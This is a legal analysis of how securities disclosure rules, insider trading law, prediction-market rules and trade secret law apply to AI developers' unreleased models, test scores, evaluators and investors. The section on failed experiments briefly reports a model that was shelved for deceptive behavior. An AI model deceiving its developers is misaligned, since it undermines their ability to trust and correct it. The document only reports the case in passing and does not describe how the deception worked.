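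The SEC said in 2000 that a company is liable for a mistake about materiality only if no reasonable person would have made it in the circumstances. A mistake that would be reckless in a prepared statement might not be reckless in an impromptu answer.

### Siebel Systems and AT&T

The SEC's first contested case under the rule also concerned remarks at a dinner, and the SEC lost. On 30 April 2003, Kenneth Goldman, chief financial officer of the business software company Siebel Systems, met an institutional investor privately in New York and then spoke at an invitation-only dinner hosted by Morgan Stanley, according to the SEC's complaint. He allegedly said that business activity was "good" or "better", that the pipeline of possible sales was "growing", and that it included some deals worth $5 million. Earlier that month, the chief executive had said publicly that any improvement would depend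 on an economic recovery.

At least four people who attended the meetings bought shares almost immediately, and Siebel's stock rose 8% the day after the dinner, on about twice its normal volume, according to WilmerHale's commentary on the case. The SEC argued that this showed Goldman had revealed something new and important.

The judge dismissed the case in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Siebel Systems, Inc* (Daniels, 2005). He compared the private remarks with the transcripts of the company's public calls and found no material difference in substance. The chief executive had publicly predicted some deals above $5 million, and the company had forecast higher revenue for the next quarter, so an investor could already have worked out that the pipeline was growing. Daniels accepted that the market's reaction was relevant, but held that it couldn't establish materiality alone. He also criticized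 the SEC for examining verb tenses and sentence structure, an approach he thought would require executives to become "linguistic experts".

The AT&T case involved internal figures rather than general impressions. In March 2016 the company learned that a steep fall in smartphone sales would leave its quarterly revenue below analysts' estimates. According to the SEC's allegations in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. AT&T, Inc* (Engelmayer, 2022), AT&T had missed those estimates in two of the previous three quarters, and this time the analysts' average was more than $1 billion above its own estimate. Three investor relations executives allegedly called analysts at about 20 firms and gave them internal sales data. The analysts cut their estimates, and AT&T's reported revenue then beat the average by 0.1%.

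The executives had been trained not to discuss any figure that wasn't already public. Engelmayer rejected AT&T's arguments that Regulation FD violated the First and Fifth Amendments and exceeded the SEC's powers. He called the evidence that the information was material and nonpublic "formidable", but the evidence about the executives' state of mind was more balanced, so he refused to decide the case for either side without a trial. In December 2022 AT&T agreed to pay $6.25 million, the largest penalty in any Regulation FD case, and the three executives agreed to pay $25,000 each (SEC, 2022). None of them admitted or denied the allegations.

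The gap AT&T allegedly tried to close was only about 2.5% of its revenue of around $40 billion for the quarter. A developer therefore can't assume it may share an internal figure just because the sum at stake is below 5% of revenue.

A test score or a launch date for an unreleased model is closer to AT&T's figures than to Goldman's qualitative remarks. The SEC's list of information that companies should check carefully for materiality also includes "new products or discoveries", whereas Daniels found that none of Goldman's remarks clearly fitted the list. If a developer has already published its latest coding scores, an executive can probably tell an investor that coding is going well, but can't safely reveal next month's score.

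### Demonstrations for analysts and meetings with shareholders

The clearest case is a private demonstration for a brokerage analyst. If the analyst watches a listed developer's unreleased model finish a week's work in an hour, the company may have disclosed a material capability even if no one states a number. The company can webcast the demonstration or ask the analyst to agree to keep it confidential until the news is public. Such an agreement makes the visit much less useful to the analyst, who can't write about the model or safely recommend the shares in the meantime.

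A company may give an analyst immaterial details, even if a skilled analyst can combine them with other information to reach an important conclusion. But it can't make a material fact immaterial by dividing it into pieces. For example, an executive shouldn't reveal the size of a chip order, the date of a sales briefing and the name of a test the model passed so that the analyst can deduce that a launch is imminent.

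A company can also reveal new information by confirming an earlier statement. The SEC staff warn that a company that privately repeats a forecast late in a quarter may be revealing how the quarter has gone. Similarly, an executive who says in late September that an October launch is "still on track" implies that the model has passed its safety review, or is about to. If the company doesn't want to disclose that publicly, it should decline to comment.

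Much the same applies to large shareholders, most of whom are investment managers and trigger the rule automatically. For others, such as a wealthy individual, the company must consider whether the person could foreseeably trade on the information. A director may meet shareholders privately, but the SEC staff suggest agreeing on the topics beforehand or having a company lawyer present. Employees who own shares aren't outside the company, so an executive can discuss an unreleased model at a staff meeting without having to make the information public.

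### Evaluators and early-access customers

Sharing results with outside evaluators doesn't usually trigger Regulation FD, because a nonprofit like METR is not a broker, adviser or fund, and it normally accepts confidentiality terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. The update says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. This rule supports their independence and also keeps them from becoming shareholders who could trade on what they learn.

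The confidentiality agreement with an evaluator should cover results as well as the model's weights and code, and should state when the evaluator may publish. Evaluators' redaction terms also affect trade secret protection. A publicly traded developer should know the publication date in advance, so that its executives don't discuss the findings with investors the day before.

Early-access programs give more people direct knowledge of a model. When Anthropic gave about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, their staff could find out what the model could do by using it. Anthropic was still private, and it announced the model publicly at the same time. If a listed developer instead gave customers a model weeks before announcing it, this wouldn't normally trigger Regulation FD, because the SEC deliberately left ordinary business communications out of the rule.

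The answer can change if a customer has a second role. A manufacturer that tests the model for its factories is just a customer, but if it also owns shares in the developer, it may be a shareholder who could foreseeably trade. If a bank's group includes a brokerage, the bank probably counts as a person associated with a broker-dealer. The developer would then be disclosing to a market professional, even if the bank's security team wants the model only to find flaws in the bank's own software.

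A confidentiality clause in the early-access terms solves this problem for all customers, so the developer doesn't have to find out which of them own its shares. The clause needs to cover what customers learn about the model's performance. Terms that protect only the software, or that invite customers to share their impressions, may not be enough.

### Journalists and government testers

Giving a journalist an advance briefing doesn't trigger Regulation FD, because the SEC left the media out of the final rule. But a commentator who writes about AI and also manages a fund may count as an investment adviser. The company should ask for an express promise of confidentiality until publication rather than assume a press embargo will protect it.

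Briefing the press doesn't make information public. If an executive reveals a material result to a room of analysts, having one reporter there doesn't make the disclosure public.

Government testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are not on the rule's list of recipients. The SEC wrote that the rule should not interfere with communications to government agencies. A listed developer can therefore send an agency a complete report on an unreleased model without filing a Form 8-K, even if the contents are material and the agency has signed no confidentiality agreement. Freedom-of-information law may still require the agency to release the report.

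The developer must still be careful about what it tells investors. If an executive privately tells a fund manager that the government has just received a worrying report on the next model, that may be a selective disclosure.

Governments can also be investors. The United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and several countries invest in technology companies through state funds. If a government tests a developer's models through an agency and holds shares in the developer through a fund, sending results to the agency is still official business, but sending them to the fund looks like disclosure to a shareholder or investment manager. The developer should ask the agency for a written promise not to share the results with the fund.

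### Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft as investors

Before a developer lists its shares, Regulation FD doesn't limit what it tells a corporate investor. Their contract determines what the investor may learn. The terms OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods for a limited time. The companies said these rights covered models intended only for research or internal use, so Microsoft could have a claim to information about a model the public might never see. Microsoft also had a nonvoting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024.

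Owning a large stake doesn't guarantee this kind of access. Court filings reported by The New York Times in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. But Google also supplied Anthropic with computing, as Amazon did, and a supplier can learn a lot from a customer's orders. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, studied these partnerships and Microsoft's, and warned in January 2025 that such deals could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others can't get.

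Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, is a listed company, so Regulation FD covers what it says about its own business and shares. Suppose a Microsoft executive privately tells an analyst that OpenAI has canceled a model that a major Microsoft product depends on. If the news is material to Microsoft, the company must publish it. If OpenAI's chief executive tells the same analyst, Regulation FD normally doesn't apply, because OpenAI isn't subject to the rule and its chief executive doesn't speak for Microsoft. If OpenAI goes public, the rule will also cover what it says about itself.

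Since Anthropic listed, Amazon and Alphabet have been shareholders in a company that must comply with Regulation FD. The rule covers shareholders who could foreseeably trade, and also any institutional investment manager that filed a Form 13F for the latest quarter. Large holders of US-listed shares use this form to report their positions, and the definition of a manager includes companies that invest their own money. Amazon and Alphabet have both filed it in recent years. If they still do, the rule covers them whether or not they are likely to trade.

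Anthropic therefore needs an express confidentiality agreement before it gives either company material information. Its cloud contracts may already include such terms, since Amazon's engineers need to know roughly when a launch will happen to prepare computing capacity for it. But Anthropic should check that those terms cover test results and release plans and haven't expired.

Information barriers keep knowledge with the engineers and managers who need it and away from the people who decide whether to buy or sell shares. A barrier can help show that a shareholder wasn't likely to trade on what its engineers knew, but it doesn't replace a promise of confidentiality when the recipient is an investment manager. Barriers also tend to fail among senior executives, because the same people may oversee both the cloud partnership and the investment. Those executives then have to stay out of decisions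 about the shares, or the company has to stop trading the shares while the information remains secret.

Even with these safeguards, Amazon may lawfully know far more about Anthropic's next model than someone who owns ten shares. The usual defense is that Amazon needs the information to run the partnership and can't lawfully trade on it. But insider trading law covers only purchases and sales, so Amazon could still benefit from good news about an unreleased model by keeping shares it would otherwise have sold.

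## Preventing trades based on unreleased capabilities

Under US insider trading law, someone who owes a duty of confidence and knows something material about an unreleased model must disclose it before trading or not trade. An employee usually has no right to publish a test result, so most staff must not trade. This applies even to an engineer who would have sold shares anyway to pay a tax bill, because the test in SEC Rule 10b5-1 is whether the trader was aware of the information at the time.

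The duty comes from a relationship, so having the information isn't enough to create the duty. A train passenger who overhears two researchers discussing a score, and has no connection to them or their company, can generally trade on it. European Union and UK law are stricter and bar trading by anyone who has inside information and knows, or should know, that it is inside information.

### Two theories of insider trading

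Under the classical theory, insiders deceive their own company's shareholders by trading its shares while hiding what they know. Under the misappropriation theory, the trader deceives the source of the information, and the shares can be in any company.

The leading case on misappropriation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner at a Minneapolis law firm whose client, Grand Metropolitan, was secretly planning to bid for the food company Pillsbury. He did no work on the bid, but he bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million when the bid became public. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, because his firm worked for the bidder. The Court held that he could still be guilty of securities fraud, since he had secretly traded on information that his firm and its client had a right to keep for themselves.

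If O'Hagan had told both the firm and the client that he intended to trade, he would not have deceived them and so would not have violated Rule 10b-5, though they could have objected on other grounds.

### Liability for tips

In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a former officer of Equity Funding, an insurance group, told the securities analyst Raymond Dirks that the company had invented much of its business. Dirks investigated and told his clients, some of whom sold their shares before the fraud became public. The Supreme Court cleared Dirks, holding that someone who receives a tip is liable only if the insider breached a duty by giving it and the recipient knew or should have known of the breach. An insider breaches that duty by tipping for a personal benefit, and the officer had only wanted to expose the fraud. By the same reasoning, a researcher who tells a journalist about a dangerous model out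 of concern for public safety is probably not tipping illegally, although she may be breaking her employment contract.

The benefit to the tipper need not be money. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court considered tips from Maher Kara, a Citigroup banker, to his brother Michael. When Michael asked for a favor, Maher offered him cash, but Michael wanted information instead. Michael passed the tips to Bassam Salman, whose trades made more than $1.5 million. The Court unanimously upheld Salman's conviction, reasoning that tipping a relative who trades is like making the trade yourself and giving the relative the profits. An engineer who describes next month's model to a brother she knows to be an active trader risks liability for the same reason.

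### Employees, contractors, customers and directors

Under the classical theory of insider trading, an employee of a listed developer who sees a material internal score can't trade the company's shares, whether he ran the test or noticed the result on a colleague's screen.

An evaluator's contractor doesn't work for the developer, but the Court noted in Dirks that accountants, consultants and other outsiders can become temporary insiders when a company gives them confidential information for its own purposes. The misappropriation theory would usually cover the contractor too. The closest recent parallel is an auditor's case, described in *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026). Polymarket is a site where people trade contracts on future events. Anthropic's policy against evaluators holding its shares wouldn't prevent bets like these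 or trades in a rival's shares.

Whether an early-access customer can legally trade on what it learns depends on its contract. SEC Rule 10b5-2 treats a promise of confidentiality as enough to create the duty that insider-trading liability requires, but courts have not settled whether it is. In 2009 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban, who had allegedly agreed to keep a company's planned share sale confidential and then sold his own shares. The judge held that Cuban would also have had to agree not to use the information. An appeals court revived the case without deciding that point, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. A promise of confidentiality satisfies Regulation FD, but early-access terms written only for that rule may not create a duty not to trade, so they should also forbid trading.

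An investor's representative who serves as a director of the developer owes duties to the developer and its shareholders. She can't trade on a material finding or pass it to the investor to trade on. A nonvoting board observer may owe only the duties in her contract, so the developer should write the same ban into that contract.

Chris Collins, then a member of Congress, sat on the board of a small Australian drug company. In 2017 he learned by email that its only important drug had failed a trial, and he phoned his son, who sold shares before the news came out. Collins pleaded guilty in 2019. An AI company director who learns that a flagship model has failed its safety review would be in much the same position.

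### Trading in other companies' shares

News about a model can affect companies that had nothing to do with it. *SEC v. Panuwat* was the first case about whether insiders may trade such companies' shares, a practice lawyers call shadow trading. In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the cancer drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation. Within minutes he bought options on shares in Incyte, another cancer drug company of similar size. Incyte's shares rose about 8% when the deal became public, and he made about $107,000.

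A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024. That September the judge refused a new trial and ordered him to pay about $321,000, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*. The judge had reasoned that the two companies were in such a small part of the drug market that news about one was material to the other, as The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* explains. Panuwat owed a duty to Medivation, whose policy banned employees from using its confidential information to trade in "another publicly traded company".

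The federal appeals court in San Francisco heard the case on 11 June 2026 and does not appear to have ruled by early December. After that phrase, Medivation's policy listed collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors, and the dispute is largely about whether that list was complete. Panuwat says it was and that it didn't include Incyte, while the SEC says the list only gave examples. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reported that one judge thought the policy was clear in Panuwat's favor, while another said any evidence that the companies competed could be enough to uphold the verdict. The law firm thought a new trial was the most Panuwat might win.

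An employee who knows that an unreleased model is exceptionally good at finding software flaws should assume that she can't sell shares in a cybersecurity company or bet against it. Security companies' shares fell after the Mythos leak in March, so she would struggle to argue that investors see no connection. If her employer's policy covers other listed companies, the case would resemble Panuwat's. The case against her would be stronger still if the security company were an early-access partner, as Cisco was for Mythos Preview.

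She would have two reasonable defenses. First, AI and cybersecurity are much larger and more varied than the part of the drug market at issue in Panuwat, and it may be unclear whether the model will help or hurt security companies. Second, investors now know that leading models can find flaws, so a modest improvement may not be material. These defenses might win in court, but they are a poor basis for deciding to trade.

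A narrower problem is trading on a flaw in a particular company's product. In 2016 the security firm MedSec found what it said were weaknesses in St. Jude Medical's heart devices and shared them with Muddy Waters, an investment firm that shorted St. Jude's stock. MedSec had done its own research and owed St. Jude no duty of confidence. An AI company's employee who used an unreleased model at work to find a similar flaw, and then traded on it, would be using the employer's information.

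The employer itself has more freedom. A developer that trades shares in security companies based on its own test results deceives no source, because the information belongs to it. Similarly, a bidder can usually buy some of its target's shares before announcing an offer. The developer could even let its staff trade on those results. That would be a surprising policy for a company that presents itself as a careful steward of dangerous technology, but US insider trading law probably allows it unless the developer learned something in confidence from its partners. EU law might not, because inside information there can relate to a listed company indirectly.

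### Officials who read capability reports

The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that insider trading law applies to members of Congress, their staff and other federal employees because they owe a duty of trust. They may not use nonpublic information from their jobs for private profit. Members and many senior officials must also report trades above $1,000 within 45 days. These reports can expose suspicious trades, but only after they have happened.

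Ethics rules go further for executive branch employees. One bars them from using nonpublic information to advance anyone's private interests, including a friend's. A criminal statute bars them from working on matters that affect their finances, with exemptions for small holdings. A government tester with a large stake in Alphabet therefore generally shouldn't work on an evaluation of Google's next model, even if she doesn't intend to sell.

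Prosecutors often add charges such as wire fraud, which require the defendant to have taken property. *United States v. Blaszczak* made those charges harder to use in cases about government information. David Blaszczak, a consultant who had worked at the agency that runs Medicare, obtained its plans for payment rates from a friend there and passed them to a hedge fund. Employees of the fund bet against companies that the changes would hurt. The jury acquitted the defendants of ordinary securities fraud, for which prosecutors had to prove a personal benefit, but convicted them of other offenses, including wire fraud. The Second Circuit upheld the convictions in 2019. After the Supreme Court told it to reconsider, it decided in 2022, by two votes to one, that the agency's confidential plans for a regulation were not property.

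An official who leaks a plan to block a model's release could rely on that ruling. The argument is weaker if the official leaks a developer's own report held by an agency. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a newspaper's confidential business information was its property, and test results that a developer submits in confidence would probably qualify. Courts have not decided which precedent governs a score that government testers produce themselves. Whichever one does, the STOCK Act and Rule 10b-5 still restrict trading on the score.

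### Prediction markets

Prediction markets are a more direct way to profit from knowledge of an unreleased model. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 if a model launches by Friday. An employee who knows it will launch by then can make a $7,000 profit on a $3,000 bet. The same $3,000 in the company's shares would earn $90 if the launch raised the price by 3%. OpenAI and Anthropic staff could also place such bets while their companies were private and had no publicly traded shares.

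In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. Four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to Drew in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, but good guessing could explain those profits.

The main US rule is Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. The rule resembles Rule 10b-5, but *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that it creates no general duty to disclose material information before trading. Companies in commodity markets routinely trade on what they know about their own business. Trading on confidential information is generally unlawful only if the trader deceptively obtained or used it in breach of a duty to its source, as in *O'Hagan*.

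The closest case to AI concerns Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer living in Switzerland. In May 2026 prosecutors accused him of using internal data on which people would top Google's search rankings to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket, making about $1.2 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes it as the first prediction-market insider trading case against a public company's employee, and notes that it involved neither earnings nor a merger. A few weeks before the search data came out, the same Polymarket account had won more than $150,000 by picking the launch day of Google's Gemini 3.0 model, Gizmodo reported. In September, Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's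 *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

Officials have also faced cases. In April 2026 the CFTC brought its first insider trading case over prediction markets, according to Katten's *Classified Intel, Crypto and a Special Forces Sergeant*. The agency accused Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier, of using classified plans to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He pleaded not guilty to parallel criminal charges. In August a White House technical adviser, Gabriel Perez, settled a CFTC case over $107,539 in profits, according to Bulusu's *CFTC enforces first major prediction market insider trading case* (2026).

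These cases depend partly on whether the contracts are swaps, a type of derivative that commodities law covers. The statutory definition includes contracts on events with potential economic consequences, but *Where The 3 Prediction Market Appellate Rulings Diverge* (Giovanetto) finds that appeals courts disagree about sports contracts. In October prosecutors argued that the Maduro contracts were "inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). The judge left the question for Van Dyke's trial, which as of 7 December was due to open (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). A contract on the launch of a major model should fit the definition easily, because customers and rivals change their plans around the launch. A contract on which model will top a leaderboard is less certain to fit. Spagnuolo also faces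 a wire fraud charge, which doesn't require a swap.

Staff can influence the events they bet on. An engineer who has bet against a March launch, for example, has a reason to delay it. Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* quotes a platform rule that bars anyone with any influence over an event from trading on it. Some people argue that informed bets are useful because they move prices toward the truth, and such bets might give the public early warning of a powerful model. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, prediction platforms themselves have courted insiders on this ground.

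Employers can discipline employees for trading on confidential information without proving fraud. OpenAI dismissed an employee who had used its confidential information on Polymarket and other prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company said its policies ban using such information for personal gain, but it didn't name the employee or describe the trades. A video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast lost his job after the prediction market Kalshi fined him $20,000 and suspended him for two years over about $4,000 of trades, Fortune (2026) reported. A developer's policy should name prediction markets, because many employees may not think of them as securities trading.

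### Controls, and how they fail

Most listed companies already have insider-trading controls for earnings and mergers, which relatively few people know about in advance. The same controls work less well when hundreds of staff use an unreleased model every day.

1. **Classify the finding.** Research, finance and legal staff decide whether it is material and record why. This fails when people learn how good a model is by using it, before anyone has written down a result. The company should therefore classify each model when wide internal use begins and review the decision as test scores arrive.

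2. **List who knows.** Access logs can produce most of the list automatically. They miss people who saw a demonstration or heard about the model at lunch, and a list of two thousand names does little to narrow an investigation. Google said that Spagnuolo had used a tool available to all employees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket*. Restricting detailed scores and launch dates to a small group helps more than listing everyone who can open the model.

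3. **Close the trading window.** Many companies let staff trade only for several weeks after each earnings report, and close the window early if something important happens. At an AI developer it might hardly ever open. Suppose a company releases a major model every 90 days, staff use each one for the last 60 days before release, and the normal window lasts 45 days. If the company closed the window whenever a new model was in use, staff could trade for at most 30 days in each cycle, and possibly for none. A better policy is to leave it open while the model is roughly what investors expect, and to close it when the model is far better, far worse or late.

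4. **Restrict related shares.** The list might include cloud partners, chip suppliers, rivals and companies whose products the model could replace. A general-purpose model affects so many industries that a complete list would be unworkable, and a short one may reveal what the model does. If a developer suddenly adds six security companies, staff can guess why. A standing ban on options and short selling, with broad index funds still allowed, gives less away.

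5. **Pre-clear trades.** Employees ask the legal department for permission, which usually expires after a few days. The reviewer may know less about the model than the person asking, and approval is no defense if the employee hid something. Someone from the research side should check requests from staff who work closely with the model.

6. **Use Rule 10b5-1 plans.** An employee who isn't aware of material nonpublic information can adopt a written plan that fixes future trades, and can then let them go ahead after learning something important. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days before the first trade. If the company hasn't yet reported results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan, they must wait until two business days after it does, up to a maximum of 120 days. Other employees wait 30 days. An officer who adopts a plan on 15 October, at a company that reports its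 annual results on 20 February, reaches the 120-day limit on 12 February. The difficulty is finding a day on which a researcher knows nothing material, and waiting doesn't cure a plan adopted on the wrong day. In 2024 a jury convicted Terren Peizer, chairman of the health company Ontrak, who had adopted plans knowing that its largest customer might leave. New employees could adopt plans covering their future share awards before they get access to unreleased models.

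7. **Reopen after publication.** Companies commonly wait one or two full trading days so that investors can absorb the news. But publishing a score doesn't put investors on equal terms with people who have used the model for months, and by then those people may be using its successor. The window should stay closed for anyone who still knows something material. At a company that always has another model in training, the researchers closest to it may be able to sell only through plans they adopted long before.

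## Claiming evaluation results as trade secrets

Insider trading law stops employees from trading on what they know about an unreleased model, and trade secret law can stop them from passing that knowledge to a rival. Companies also use the term "trade secret" more loosely, to explain why the public can't see the evidence behind a safety report. They rarely have to prove that the evidence qualifies, because a company can usually decline to publish its own information for any reason. A court examines the claim only if the company sues someone for taking or revealing the information, or if a law that requires disclosure makes an exception for trade secrets.

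### What the statutes require

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. Almost every state has also enacted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a 1979 model law. Both protect nearly any kind of business or technical information that meets two conditions. The information must have actual or potential economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

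A federal suit requires a link between the secret and a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. A model that staff use to build commercial products probably has that link. The owner must also prove misappropriation, meaning that someone acquired the secret improperly, or used or revealed it in breach of a duty. Studying a released product to learn how it works is lawful, and so is independent discovery. Courts can order people to stop using a secret and can award damages. If the misappropriation was willful, they can award an additional sum of up to twice those damages.

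New York never adopted the Uniform Act. Its courts have relied on an older definition of a trade secret that excludes single events in a business, such as the terms of a secret bid, so a one-off test result might not qualify there.

### Six kinds of information about a model

Suppose a rival obtains a file about an unreleased model. The developer's claim depends on what the file contains.

A rival that learned a developer's unpublished headline score would know how far behind it was, and might cut its prices or bring a launch forward. Courts have protected comparable information, such as costs and sales plans, so a trade secret claim to the score is plausible. But the developer would find it hard to prove large damages, because nobody can build anything from a score and its value may last only a few weeks.

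A developer's private task set is one of its clearest trade secrets. If each of CoBench's 449 problems took an engineer 20 hours to prepare at $150 an hour, a rival could save about $1.35 million by copying them. The rival could also train a model on the problems, which would raise the model's score without making it much better at the work they test. The problems contain Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages, so anyone who stole them would also learn about its engineering.

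A method for drawing out a model's abilities might combine a prompt, software tools and a way of choosing among many attempts. A rival that learned the method could try it on its own models the same day. Trade secret statutes expressly cover methods and techniques, so a developer's claim to such a method is strong unless the method is already in the research literature. A developer can also claim a new combination of published steps, but it must identify the combination precisely to the court.

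The results of a failed experiment can also be a trade secret. The official comment to the Uniform Act says that research showing a process won't work could be very valuable to a competitor. If a rival had a 30% chance of trying the same $20 million training run, learning of the failure would save it $6 million on average. But it is hard for the developer to prove that a rival used the information, because the evidence is that the rival didn't try something. Rivals also gain more from knowing why an experiment failed than from knowing that it failed. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, other developers could have learned much more from the training choices behind its deceptive behavior than from the cancellation.

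Internal speed-up data could show which parts of research AI has taken over and how much staff time and computing each part now needs. A rival could use this to decide what to automate next. An overall speed-up figure is less useful, and outsiders may be able to estimate it. Anthropic had reported on its blog that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From that figure, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the code was of the same quality as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with it. Still, Anthropic would struggle to claim secrecy for a rough figure that people can derive from what it has published.

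The details behind a figure like Anthropic's fourfold productivity estimate can still be secret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what the estimate might have meant. One reading is that AI helped as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings. Redwood thought a gain that large very unlikely. A rival with the underlying data would know what the estimate meant.

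Rivals who learn that a developer has reached a milestone know that it is possible. Other governments learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that atomic weapons worked, though not how to design them. Researchers may persist with a difficult approach if they know someone has made it work. Even so, the trade-secret claim over this fact is probably the weakest of the six. In 2006 a California appeals court refused to make websites reveal who had leaked Apple's plans for a music recording device. The decision rested mainly on journalists' rights, but the judges also observed that nothing in the websites' articles would help anyone build a competing product, which is usually true of news of a milestone as well.

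Releasing the model affects these claims differently:

| Information | Does release end the secrecy? |
|---|---|
| Headline score | Yes on a public test, because anyone can run it. On a private test the exact score stays secret, but similar tests may give a close estimate. |
| Private task set | No, unless the questions leak. |
| Method of drawing out abilities | Only if users can see the method or work it out from the product. |
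| Failed experiment | No. |
| Internal speed-up data | No, but the data lose value as rivals measure their own gains. |
| Fact that a milestone was reached | Yes if users can observe the ability. No if the milestone concerns the pace of internal research. |

A developer that runs its private questions on a rival's model sends those questions to the rival's servers, so it should first check what the rival may do with them.

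### Information that is only confidential or embarrassing

A confidentiality agreement can cover information that no competitor would want. If the recipient reveals it, the company can sue for breach of contract, but it usually has no contract claim against a newspaper or rival that never signed. A trade secret claim can reach anyone who knows, or should know, that the information came from a breach of confidence.

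Software companies have long used contracts to control test results that aren't secret. Some database licenses forbid customers from publishing benchmark scores without permission, even though any customer can run the tests. In 2003, a New York judge barred the antivirus company Network Associates from telling customers they needed its consent to publish reviews or test results.

Embarrassing information is a trade secret only if it also has value to competitors. It helps to ask who would act differently after reading it. Anthropic's lapse over the contractor chats mostly interests customers and regulators, but a description of how its safety filters work and what gets past them could help a competitor build its own filters.

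A company may confuse protecting a trade secret with hiding a fact from investors, either sincerely or because it is convenient. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, testified in 2021 that the company had kept quiet about running blood tests on modified commercial machines because the modifications were a trade secret. They may have been, but investors thought Theranos was using its own analyzer, and the jury convicted her of defrauding them.

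### Reasonable measures and outside evaluators

Trade secret law doesn't require perfect security. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled for the chemical company DuPont against photographers who had flown over its unfinished methanol plant to learn about a secret process. The judges thought it unreasonable to expect DuPont to roof over a construction site. Similarly, a developer can let thousands of employees use a model without losing protection if they have promised confidentiality and the developer limits access to the most sensitive details.

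Showing information to an evaluator doesn't end secrecy if the evaluator agrees to keep it confidential. The developer's protection then depends partly on how the evaluator handles the information. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

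METR (2026) also reported two security incidents that year. In March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May they probed its systems and tried to get internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. An incident like this wouldn't normally destroy a developer's trade-secret claim, though a court might be less sympathetic if the developer knew about a weakness and kept sending files.

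The wording of the agreement also matters. The software company Convolve lost part of a trade secret case in 2013 because its agreement required it to confirm in writing, within 20 days, that information it had disclosed orally was confidential, and it hadn't done so. A company could easily make the same mistake with an evaluator that has employee-like access, as METR does at Anthropic, because the evaluator will learn a great deal from conversations and shared screens. The agreement should therefore cover whatever the evaluator observes. It should also last as long as the secret does, because some courts have held that a company loses protection when the recipient's promise of confidentiality expires.

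The agreement should settle who owns the results, because a score may reveal something about both the evaluator's tasks and the developer's unreleased model. Under the federal act, the owner is the person with rightful title to the secret or a license to it. An independent contractor usually keeps what it creates unless the contract says otherwise, so an evaluator has a fair claim to its results. But even if it owns a score, it may have no right to publish it, because it got the score through confidential access.

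METR's arrangement with Anthropic made ownership less important. According to Brinsa, METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic controlled the evidence. An evaluator that works for several developers also needs a contract term on reusing methods, because otherwise it may not know whether it can test one company's model with a method it learned at another.

### What employees can lawfully reveal

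Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person isn't liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets in court filings made under seal. It doesn't cover social media posts or disclosures to journalists, and the statute doesn't mention claims for breach of contract.

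Employers must tell employees, contractors and consultants about this immunity in any agreement that governs confidential information, or refer them to a policy that explains it. A company that doesn't notify someone in either way can't recover the extra damages or its legal fees from that person.

The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. He said he was reporting wrongdoing, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the court didn't yet have the facts needed to establish the immunity.

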